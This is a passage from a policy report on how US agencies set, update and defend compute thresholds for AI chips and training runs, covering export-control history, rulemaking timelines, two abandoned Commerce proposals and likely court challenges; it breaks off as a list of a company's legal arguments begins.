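Defense officials told GAO they chose 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they believed they could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign military. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs. GAO also cites a 2001 finding, made when the limit was 85,000 MTOPS, by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. It found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

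So the government updated the limit to keep up with the computer market, rather than trying to keep a fixed military capability out of reach. That record is encouraging for AI thresholds that rise to cover only the leading developers, but it offers almost no evidence about thresholds that must fall as algorithms improve. An exempt agency can clearly raise a limit every few months when it wants to, and companies will push it to do so. But the companies that asked for higher supercomputer limits would have had good reason to oppose lower ones, and none of the changes in the table tested whether the government could have overcome that opposition.

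### The defense bill of late 2026

Congress may soon use another annual defense bill to control AI chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating chip provisions from four separate bills for the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, but the provisions were still proposals. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) had likewise said only that Congress "may move" on chip exports before the new members arrived.

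As in 1997, many in Congress think the executive branch has been too permissive with exports. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A statutory ban would stop BIS from granting such approvals, however quickly it can change its own rules.

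It is unsettled whether the ban would set a number in law, since Lau and colleagues describe it as covering "the most advanced chips" and give no TPP figure. Congress could write in a figure, refer to the limits in BIS's regulations, or let BIS decide which chips count as the most advanced. A figure written into law would need a way to be updated. If the 1997 threshold of 2,000 MTOPS had never been updated, the notification rule would have covered essentially every new desktop computer by 2004.

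Congress could copy the 1997 law and let the executive branch change the threshold after a report and a waiting period. But that law required the wait for lower thresholds as well as higher ones. With AI chips, 60 days' notice of a lower threshold would give Chinese companies time to stockpile, so it would make more sense to require the wait only when BIS wants to raise the threshold.

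## Making and changing a compute rule by notice and comment

A domestic AI safety regulator that wanted to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 training operations would have to do the same kind of technical work as BIS, then publicly defend the new threshold before it became binding. If everything went well, this could take about nine months. Important safety rules have usually taken much longer, with averages ranging from two and a half to nearly eight years, depending on the agency and the starting point used. In studies that break down the time, agencies spent more than half of it before publishing a proposal.

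### From evidence to a binding number

Suppose Congress has already given the regulator the power to change its threshold. The regulator would start by collecting evidence that models trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations need attention. It would want test results for some of those models, estimates of algorithmic progress and a list of the developers that the lower threshold would newly cover. Developers mostly don't publish their training compute, so the regulator might have to ask them for it. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), agency officials said that this early work has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the process.

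The regulator also has to estimate costs and benefits. Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis if a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and a simpler assessment for other significant rules. Requiring developers to send the government a report would probably cost them far less than that, but requiring them to test each model for months before release might cost more. The benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on the chance that a model between the two thresholds does serious harm, and nobody has a good figure for that.

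The Regulatory Flexibility Act also requires agencies to analyze a rule's effects on small businesses. This analysis probably gets harder each time the regulator lowers the threshold, because the rule then covers smaller companies. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get White House approval before collecting new information from companies. Officials told GAO that these two laws took more of their resources than the White House's newer demands for analysis. Agencies mentioned at least 29 other requirements in 139 major rules, but most of the rules triggered only a handful.

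The draft then goes to OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules. Its formal review typically lasts 60 days but may last 120 or longer, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. OIRA often wants changes, and 10 of the 12 reviewed rules that GAO examined closely changed during the review. In 5 of those 10, the changes affected the text of the regulation. A compute threshold could therefore change at this stage.

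The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments. The APA sets no minimum comment period. Executive Order 12866 recommends 60 days in most cases, though agencies in a hurry often allow 30. Only a few companies train models near 10^26 operations, so a regulator might receive fewer comments than the EPA does on air pollution, but they would be long and technical. If the comments persuaded the regulator to choose a very different threshold, it might have to publish a second proposal.

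The revised rule goes back to OIRA and then to the Federal Register. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports that the gap between OIRA's release of a rule and its publication has sometimes exceeded six months. The rule then normally takes effect after at least 30 days, or 60 if it is "major", which generally means an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

| Step | Legal minimum | Usual time | Shortest realistic time |
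|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence, estimate costs and benefits, draft | None | Often more than a year | 3 months |
| OIRA reviews the proposal | None | About 60 days | 1 month |
| Public comments | None in the APA | 30 to 60 days | 1 month |
| Answer comments and revise | None | Several months to several years | 2 months |
| OIRA reviews the final rule | None | About 60 days | 1 month |
| Wait after publication | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | 30 to 60 days | 1 month |
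| **Total** | | | **9 months** |

The last column is an optimistic estimate. The fastest rule in GAO's sample, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on online forums for shareholders, took three months to propose and another five to finish. OIRA didn't review it, because the SEC's rules were exempt at the time. A compute regulator that matched this schedule while going through two OIRA reviews would do about as well as any agency GAO looked at.

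The regulator's evidence would go out of date during those nine months. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that was right when the staff started work would be 2.3 times too high when it took effect. At sixfold a year, it would be 3.8 times too high. A regulator that can tolerate a tenfold error could accept either result. A regulator could also base the threshold on the efficiency it expects when the rule takes effect, but it would have to defend that forecast as well as the rest of the rule.

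### How long rules have taken

GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, then read the files and interviewed officials. The rules took just over four years on average, measured from the agencies' own best estimates of when they began work. The table gives averages by agency, calculated from GAO's figures for each rule.

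| Agency (four rules each) | Start to proposal | Proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

Across all 16 rules, agencies took on average about 2.6 years to prepare a proposal and another 1.6 years to turn it into a final rule. GAO acknowledges that 16 rules are too few to represent the whole government. A couple of very slow rules also raise the average, including a Food and Drug Administration rule on drug labels for physicians that took nearly 14 years. The median time from proposal to final rule was only about a year.

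The most useful comparison for compute thresholds is probably the Transportation Department's fuel-economy standard for light trucks. Like a compute threshold, it is a technical number that the agency has to revise as technology improves. The department took about 20 months to propose the new standard and 8 more to finish it. But it had been setting such standards since the 1970s, so it already had the methods and staff. A new AI regulator's first rule would probably take longer, though its later rules might not.

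Workplace safety rules have taken much longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. GAO counted from the date OSHA first announced work on a standard in the Federal Register or, failing that, first listed it on its regulatory agenda. The time from proposal to final rule averaged 39 months.

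OSHA faces some obstacles that an AI regulator might not. Its statute requires a public hearing on a proposed standard if someone asks for one, and officials and outside experts told GAO that courts hold its standards to an unusually demanding test. They also blamed shifting priorities, because staff would drop several standards to work on one that had become urgent. Nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable were finished faster but still took 55 months on average, and Congress had exempted at least three of them from some of the usual steps.

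When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it let the agency adopt existing industry standards without taking comments during its first two years. Four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority of these standards had not changed since, despite large advances in equipment and machinery. OSHA had adopted them quickly, but it had to use the slower notice-and-comment procedure to update them. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position if Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 into its statute as a starting point and left later changes to ordinary rulemaking.

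### Why the counts disagree

Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the "ossification" thesis, which holds that the courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many demands on agencies that they can barely make rules any more. They found that agencies issue plenty of rules and do so fairly quickly. Their data included 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), and agencies finished the majority well within two years of proposing them.

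Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first listing on the regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the EPA (reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, 2016).

| Count | Rules | When the clock starts | Total time | Proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules at four agencies | Agency's estimate of when work began | Just over 4 years | 1.6 years |
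| GAO, 2012 | 58 significant OSHA standards | First public notice or agenda listing | 7 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Public Citizen, 2016 | Economically significant rules | First agenda listing | About 2.5 years | |
| Yackee and Yackee, 2010 | 14,495 rules at all agencies | Proposal | | Mostly well under 2 years |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates start from the same point. GAO's 16 rules took 1.6 years from proposal to final rule, close to Yackee and Yackee's finding for the government as a whole. Yackee and Yackee don't count the work before a proposal, which took more than half the total time in both of GAO's samples. The agenda is also an imperfect starting point, because agencies may work on a rule for years before listing it, or list one and then do little.

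Most of the remaining difference between the two studies' figures comes from which rules they included. Yackee and Yackee included everything that agencies listed as more than routine, and many of those rules would have mattered only to a few people. GAO chose significant rules, most of them on health, safety and the environment. A compute threshold for frontier AI would be a significant rule, so GAO's figures are probably the better guide to how long the first one would take. Later rules that change only the number might be more like the ordinary rules in Yackee and Yackee's larger dataset.

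### Does procedure cause the delay?

Yackee and Yackee also tested whether extra procedures slow rules down by comparing rules that had to go through a given procedure, such as White House review, with rules that did not. Their statistical model controlled for other influences, such as a department's budget size and any deadline set by Congress or a court. If the ossification thesis were right, the rules with more procedure should have taken longer.

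They instead found that White House review was associated with faster completion, as were three other procedures, including analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Review was associated with additional delay only among the small group of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. They suggest that agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will examine, but that review becomes a further obstacle once a rule has been held up for other reasons.

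This is good evidence against the idea that each added procedure makes a rule slower, but it doesn't show that procedures cause no delay. The White House reviews the more important rules, and these might move quickly because a President wants them, despite the review. The test also measures time only from the proposal, so it leaves out the months an agency spends on economic analysis beforehand. And all the rules in the test went through notice and comment, so we can't use the results to estimate how much time an agency saves by skipping it, as BIS does.

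In a later study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked at the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. They compared rules from before 1976 with later ones because critics date ossification to the mid-1970s. They found only weak and mixed evidence that rulemaking had become harder. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) answered that we need a standard for how long is too long, and that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress gives them. He has a point, since a rule can be quick by historical standards and still arrive too late. But missed deadlines might show only that Congress sets unrealistic ones or gives agencies too little money.

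The studies can also miss rules that agencies never propose, such as a new compute threshold that a regulator decides isn't worth the trouble. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson found that the EPA generally finished its rules within one and a half to two years, and that the strictest procedures added little time. But he warns that the agency may have been avoiding notice and comment for its most contentious rules, which would make the remaining ones look quick.

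Politics may affect the pace of rulemaking more than either side of this debate allows. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, finds that agencies hurry to finish rules when the political climate is favorable and wait when it isn't. If so, the average time an agency took on past rules is a poor forecast for a contested AI rule, which could be finished much faster or slower depending on the political climate.

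Few newer counts exist. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again found little sign that agencies struggle to issue rules. This is weaker evidence about a federal AI regulator because it relies on officials' own accounts of state rulemaking.

### The executive orders of 2025

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump issued in early 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. A new AI regulator would have few rules of its own to repeal. It could invoke the order's exception for national security functions, though that would be more convincing for a rule about bioweapons than for one about consumer harm. Raising a compute threshold would probably count as deregulation, so the order makes it easier to raise a threshold than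 to lower it.

The SEC's rules were the fastest in GAO's 2009 sample, possibly in part because the SEC was exempt from OIRA review. Executive Order 14215 has since extended that review to independent commissions, including the SEC, so Congress can no longer assume that setting up an AI regulator as an independent commission would exempt it.

It's too early to measure how these orders have affected the length of rulemaking. A significant rule begun in 2025 would be finished in 2029 if it took GAO's average of four years. Any slowdown could also have causes other than the orders. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS seems to have done less between January 2025 and mid-2026 than in the four years before, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. That apparent slowdown was in export controls, which BIS can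 issue without taking comments.

### Two rules finished within four months of proposal

An agency using notice and comment can go from a proposed rule to a final one in less than four months, as two technology rules from the end of the Biden administration show. The Commerce Department proposed its restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected vehicles on 26 September 2024 and published the final rule 16 weeks later, on 16 January 2025. On 29 October 2024, the Justice Department proposed restricting transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries, and it published the final rule ten weeks later, on 8 January 2025. Each agency gave the public about a month to comment.

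The data rule is a particularly close parallel because its duties depend on numerical thresholds, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genomic data on more than 100. The Justice Department had to choose each number, explain it and answer objections to it, much as a compute regulator would.

The ten and sixteen weeks leave out much of the work. Both agencies had asked for early comments in March 2024, in notices that described the problem and possible solutions. From those notices, each rule took about ten months to reach final publication and 12 or 13 months to take effect. That is a little longer than the nine-month calendar above, even though the White House strongly supported both rules and officials wanted to finish before 20 January. GAO notes that since 1948 rulemaking has increased in the last months of every administration that was handing over to the other party.

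Both rules also used IEEPA powers and dealt with foreign adversaries, so either agency could have tried to defend a hasty process by arguing that the foreign-affairs exemption excused it from taking comments. That argument would be much weaker for a regulator of domestic AI training, which would have more reason to allow a longer comment period and answer comments more fully. The two rules show that an agency can read comments and publish a detailed rule within a few months, but they are weaker evidence that a domestic regulator could safely do so.

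### Checking who rents American cloud computing

The Commerce Department proposed two other rules in 2024 that are closer to domestic AI regulation, and finished neither. One would have made American cloud companies check who their foreign customers are.

In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, which required Commerce to propose such a rule within 180 days and to use notice and comment. Commerce asked for early comments that September but didn't publish a proposal until 29 January 2024, three years after the order. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added a provision that cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

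The proposal would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs similar to banks' checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement. The government could also have restricted particular foreign users' access to American cloud services. Companies that failed to comply would have faced civil and criminal penalties. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* reports a concern that American providers would be at a disadvantage, because allied countries had announced no similar rules and foreign customers could go elsewhere.

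Comments on Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers closed on 29 April 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. The comment period lasted three months, about three times as long as those for the connected-vehicle and data rules. Commerce did not publish a final rule in the almost nine months between the close of comments and the change of administration. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, though the entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the document.

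The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since introduced some customer checks, but only for data centers abroad (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

### Reporting training runs above 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110 set a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report on their models. It told Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this as a broad definition to be followed by a more detailed regulatory one, which an agency can change far more easily than Congress can change a statute. Commerce would thus have become the first federal agency with an ongoing duty to keep a training-compute threshold up to date.

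The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, on 11 September 2024, a little over ten months after the order. It would have required American companies to report every quarter on large training runs and large computing clusters, and to answer BIS's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. As the Defense Production Act requires, BIS allowed 30 days for comments.

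Some of the comments were critical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. BIS could have met this objection simply by changing the reporting interval. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected to the use of computing thresholds. This objection was more fundamental, but BIS could have answered that the threshold only determined who had to report.

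President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had published a final rule. The proposal still appeared at the "final rule stage" in the department's spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing is probably weak evidence of what BIS intended, because the same agenda, which came out around September, gave July and August target dates for several rules that BIS had not yet issued.

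Both proposals seem dormant as of 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of that year's agenda, lists neither as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so it doesn't show whether Commerce has formally withdrawn them.

### What stopped the two proposals

The comment procedure doesn't explain why these proposals failed. Comments on the training-run proposal closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of administration, and BIS had even more time to finish the cloud rule. Comments on the connected-vehicle proposal closed later, on 28 October, but BIS still finished that rule before the administration changed. The Justice Department published its final rule on data only 40 days after its comment period ended.

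Industry opposition might have contributed, especially for the cloud rule, where companies could point to foreign competitors. But the known objections to the training-run rule don't look strong enough to have stopped an administration determined to finish it. It's more likely that BIS had too few people to finish everything before January and gave priority to other rules. After the November election, it also had good reason to prefer rules the next President was likely to keep, such as the one against Chinese technology in cars, over one carrying out an order that Trump had promised to revoke.

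The change of administration then ended any remaining chance that the two proposals would become final rules. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, and with it the AI part of the cloud proposal. Some legal authority remained, because Executive Order 13984, Trump's own order on cloud customers, was still in force and the training-run proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act. The new administration could have finished a version of either rule but evidently didn't want to.

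Notice and comment made the training-run rule easier to abandon. If BIS could have issued it as an interim final rule in September 2024, developers would have had a binding duty to report before the new President took office, and he would have had to act to end it. This might not have mattered much, because BIS later neutralized the AI Diffusion Rule just by announcing that it would not enforce that rule.

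A later administration that wanted to revive the training-run proposal would probably have to start the rulemaking again, because the comments and evidence date from 2024. If algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about a ninth of the compute, and BIS would have to explain why it was still proposing the old threshold.

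## Defending a compute rule in court

A company can sue either kind of agency over a compute threshold, but it has far fewer arguments against BIS. The table compares a threshold that BIS sets under ECRA with one that a domestic regulator sets under the APA.

| What the company argues | Against BIS | Against a domestic regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The agency should have taken comments first | No claim under the APA | Yes |
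| The agency ignored important comments or evidence | No claim under the APA | Yes |
| The agency misread its statute | Only if it broke a clear and specific prohibition | Yes, and the court reads the statute for itself |
| The rule violates the Constitution | Yes | Yes |

### Claims that survive against BIS

Judges can still hear a claim that BIS acted beyond the powers Congress gave it (an ultra vires claim). Courts assume that when Congress limits an agency's power, it wants someone to enforce the limit.

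Cordell's *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* describes how an exporter, Dart, won such a case in 1988 under the export law that preceded ECRA. The Commerce Department had accused Dart of shipping machinery to Czechoslovakia without a licence, and an administrative law judge dismissed the charges. The statute allowed the department to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision. An assistant secretary instead reversed it, fined Dart $150,000 and barred him from exporting for 15 years. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases about agencies, held that the department had no power to reverse. Cordell warns that such a victory may achieve little, because the court only sends the case back and the agency can reach the same result by a permitted route.

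Most companies won't find an error this clear. The leading case under ECRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). In July 2020 BIS put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labor from Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and argued that BIS couldn't list companies for human rights abuses. ECRA requires BIS to keep a list of threatening foreign companies, and that provision refers to purposes such as preventing terrorism and the spread of weapons, while human rights appear in a different part of the act.

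Changji had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. This is a harder test than in an ordinary case about the meaning of a statute, where its argument would have been respectable. The judges compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely works. A catch-all provision in ECRA lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless some law prohibits it. The judges thought that listing human rights abusers fell comfortably within this provision. They also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs.

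Changji had asked for a less demanding test, arguing that ECRA removes only APA review. The D.C. Circuit (2022) had rejected that argument eleven days earlier in a case brought by FedEx. The judges in Changji's case also doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim when an agency breaks its own regulations rather than a statute. If BIS misapplied its TPP formula to a chip, the manufacturer might therefore have no way to get the mistake corrected in court.

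Both decisions came before Loper Bright, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Loper Bright probably doesn't help companies much against BIS, because the Court based it on the APA's provisions for court review, which ECRA excludes. In 2025 the Court also endorsed the narrow test for ultra vires claims in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas, a case about nuclear waste storage. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects courts to uphold BIS's broad findings about national security, but urges BIS to give listed companies facts and cite the provisions it relies on.

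Challengers can still bring constitutional claims, but few apply to a compute threshold. Due process protects people from losing liberty or property without fair procedures, but it doesn't entitle every company affected by a general rule to a hearing. Foreign companies without property or a presence in the United States usually can't invoke it. Cordell adds that nobody has a general constitutional right to trade internationally.

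A due process claim fits better when the government singles out a company, as it does with an "is informed" letter. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, should have seen the unclassified evidence against it before the President ordered it to sell its wind farm projects. But under BIS's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), the government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

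### Free speech and model weights

Exporters came closest to defeating a technical export control on constitutional grounds in the 1990s, when the government required licences to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licensing system because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

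BIS's freedom from court review is an advantage when BIS controls chips, but it could be a constitutional defect if BIS required licences to publish something that counts as speech.

Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before that happened. A few months later the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it.

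Model weights are harder to defend as speech. They are billions of numbers that a computer produces during training, and programmers can't read them as they read source code. A company that sends secret weights to its own data center in another country is hardly expressing an idea to anyone. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better argument, though BIS could reply that it is regulating what the model does, not what the researcher wants to say.

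The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights, so BIS avoided having to defend a control on them, which would have been the harder case. The remote-access rule then removed the control on weights altogether, as Holland & Knight notes, so developers currently have no such control to challenge. If BIS reintroduces one, it will be much easier to defend for closed models than for open ones.

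### The dispute over remote access

The remote-access rule is a good test of how much ECRA protects BIS, because companies have a serious argument that BIS lacked the power to make part of the rule. ECRA covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. BIS itself used to hold that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

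Challengers could add that BIS itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, the unpassed bill to extend its powers. They could also object to the rule's reach after a sale. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) points out that the rule restricts the use of chips already outside the United States, as well as the sale of new ones.

The government would probably answer that it is still controlling chips, and that the service matters only because it determines what the chips are used for. BIS has long required licences for exports meant for forbidden uses. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in the item's use or user, and ECRA has a similar definition. A data center abroad therefore arguably makes a transfer when it starts serving a restricted company, even if the chips stay where they are.

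BIS also calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even when they operate outside China, and it reminded exporters of this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If such a company can't buy the chips for its office in Singapore, BIS can reasonably argue that letting it rent them would defeat the purpose of the licence requirement.

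The Changji decision gives the government answers to most of the other arguments. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the purposes of the Entity List, and Changji argued that BIS must therefore not already have had that power. The D.C. Circuit replied that the bill might simply settle the dispute, and that a bill Congress had not enacted couldn't create a clear legal command. BIS's support for the remote-access bill is more embarrassing for the government, but neither that support nor the old advisory opinions amount to a statutory prohibition.

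A court would probably uphold most of the rule. The challengers would have a much better chance if the APA applied, because a judge would decide whether a new customer counts as a "transfer" and BIS would have to explain why it abandoned its earlier advice.

Two parts of BIS's position look weaker even under the narrow test. One is the requirement that data centers already serving restricted companies obtain a licence within 90 days. These data centers have not exported anything or changed how they use their chips since the rule took effect, and WilmerHale note that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. But the penalty BIS mentions in the rule is "future export restrictions", which it has ample power to impose, so a data center might win the legal argument and still be unable to buy more chips.

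The other weak point is BIS's claim that its 2023 rule already covered data centers used mainly by restricted companies. National Law Review calls this position retroactive, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. If BIS tried to fine a company over a 2024 deal, the company could argue under the due process clause that it had no fair warning. The D.C. Circuit threw out an EPA fine against General Electric for this reason in 1995, and a company that had read BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 would have a strong case. If it won, it would escape the fine, but the new threshold would remain in force.

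No lawsuit against the rule appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since the comment period was still open and the 90-day deadline for existing data centers had not yet passed. Companies that depend on BIS for other licences may also prefer to negotiate, especially when they would probably lose in court.

### What a domestic regulator has to defend

A domestic regulator would have to defend its reasoning as well as its authority, and a court could stop its rule over one badly answered comment. This happened to the EPA in Ohio v. EPA (2024). In 2023, the EPA had issued a plan for 23 states to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders. The EPA chose the required pollution controls by estimating how much each level of spending would reduce pollution across the whole group.

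During the comment period, some commenters asked whether the same controls would make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA replied that the plan would continue to apply to the remaining states. Separate court rulings later removed 12 of the 23 states. Five justices put the plan on hold during the litigation because they thought the EPA had not explained why the controls still suited the remaining states. Justice Barrett and three other dissenters thought the number of states probably made little difference to the calculation, and that commenters had barely raised the point.

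A regulator has to plan for the majority's approach, even though the dissent may well have been right about the pollution. Suppose the regulator justifies a new compute threshold by estimating the benefits of covering 20 more developers, half of whom release open models. A commenter might then ask whether the threshold would still be worthwhile without the open models. It is no longer safe to answer only that the rest of the rule would survive, so the regulator should redo the estimate without those models and publish the result.

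The regulator also has to show that Congress let it choose the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses a case about electric motors to show how Loper Bright changes what courts do with an unclear statute. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute unclear and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today the court would decide for itself which definition fit the statute better, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

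A statute that told a regulator to test "frontier models" without mentioning a threshold would invite the same lawsuit. So would one based on an early draft of California's SB 1047, which covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A regulator could sensibly convert that standard into a lower threshold each year, but a company could argue that Congress had not authorized the conversion. Congress can avoid most of the problem by expressly telling the regulator to set and update the number. But power to change the number might not let the regulator count something new, such as compute used at inference.

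Even with such a provision, companies may invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, when it stopped the EPA from using an old provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. A change to a reporting threshold under an express power would be unlikely to face this challenge. A regulator that relied on a general consumer-protection law to ban training above 3 × 10^25 operations would be much more vulnerable to it.

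It's less clear how the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. In Learning Resources v. Trump (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs, but no majority agreed on whether the doctrine applies there. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on the doctrine and rejected an exception for foreign affairs. Three more agreed with the result but thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The three dissenters argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply in this area.

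The decision gives BIS some reason to worry, because a remote-access rule that reshapes the world's cloud market arguably raises a major question too. But the major questions doctrine requires an agency to show that Congress clearly granted it a power, while a company suing under ECRA must show that Congress clearly prohibited the power's use. A court would have to relax the test in Changji before the doctrine could help the company much.

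A company could also argue that Congress gave the agency too much legislative power. This argument rarely succeeds because Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court kept that easy test in a 2025 case about telephone subsidies. A statute that told the regulator to cover models likely to have specified dangerous capabilities should pass the test.

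### Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25

Suppose Congress has expressly allowed the regulator to change its threshold to keep covering the same capability. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations thirteen months ago and thinks algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. The new threshold should be:

10^26 / 3^(13/12) ≈ 3 × 10^25

A company with a model trained on 4 × 10^25 operations would challenge this formula's use of 3 for the annual improvement. The 2024 study behind the usual estimate had a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.3. At those rates, the right threshold could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 5.3 × 10^25. The company could argue that a threshold of 5 × 10^25, which would exclude its model, also fits the evidence.

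This objection would probably fail by itself. In WorldCom v. FCC (2001), the D.C. Circuit explained that an agency's number has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness" but doesn't have to be the best one. Courts are reluctant to move a line when any line would leave somebody just on the wrong side. The regulator should still explain why it chose the middle of the range and didn't wait for better evidence.

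The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) exceeded the limits of this tolerance when it tried to cap the size of cable companies. In 1993 it decided that no company could serve more than 30% of subscribers. The D.C. Circuit rejected the figure in 2001 for lack of evidence. The FCC adopted 30% again in December 2007, but the court struck it down in 2009, partly because the agency had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. That left the FCC with no cap. A compute regulator could make the same mistake if it defended a threshold with old benchmarks after new training methods had changed what small models could do.

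The company would have several other arguments:

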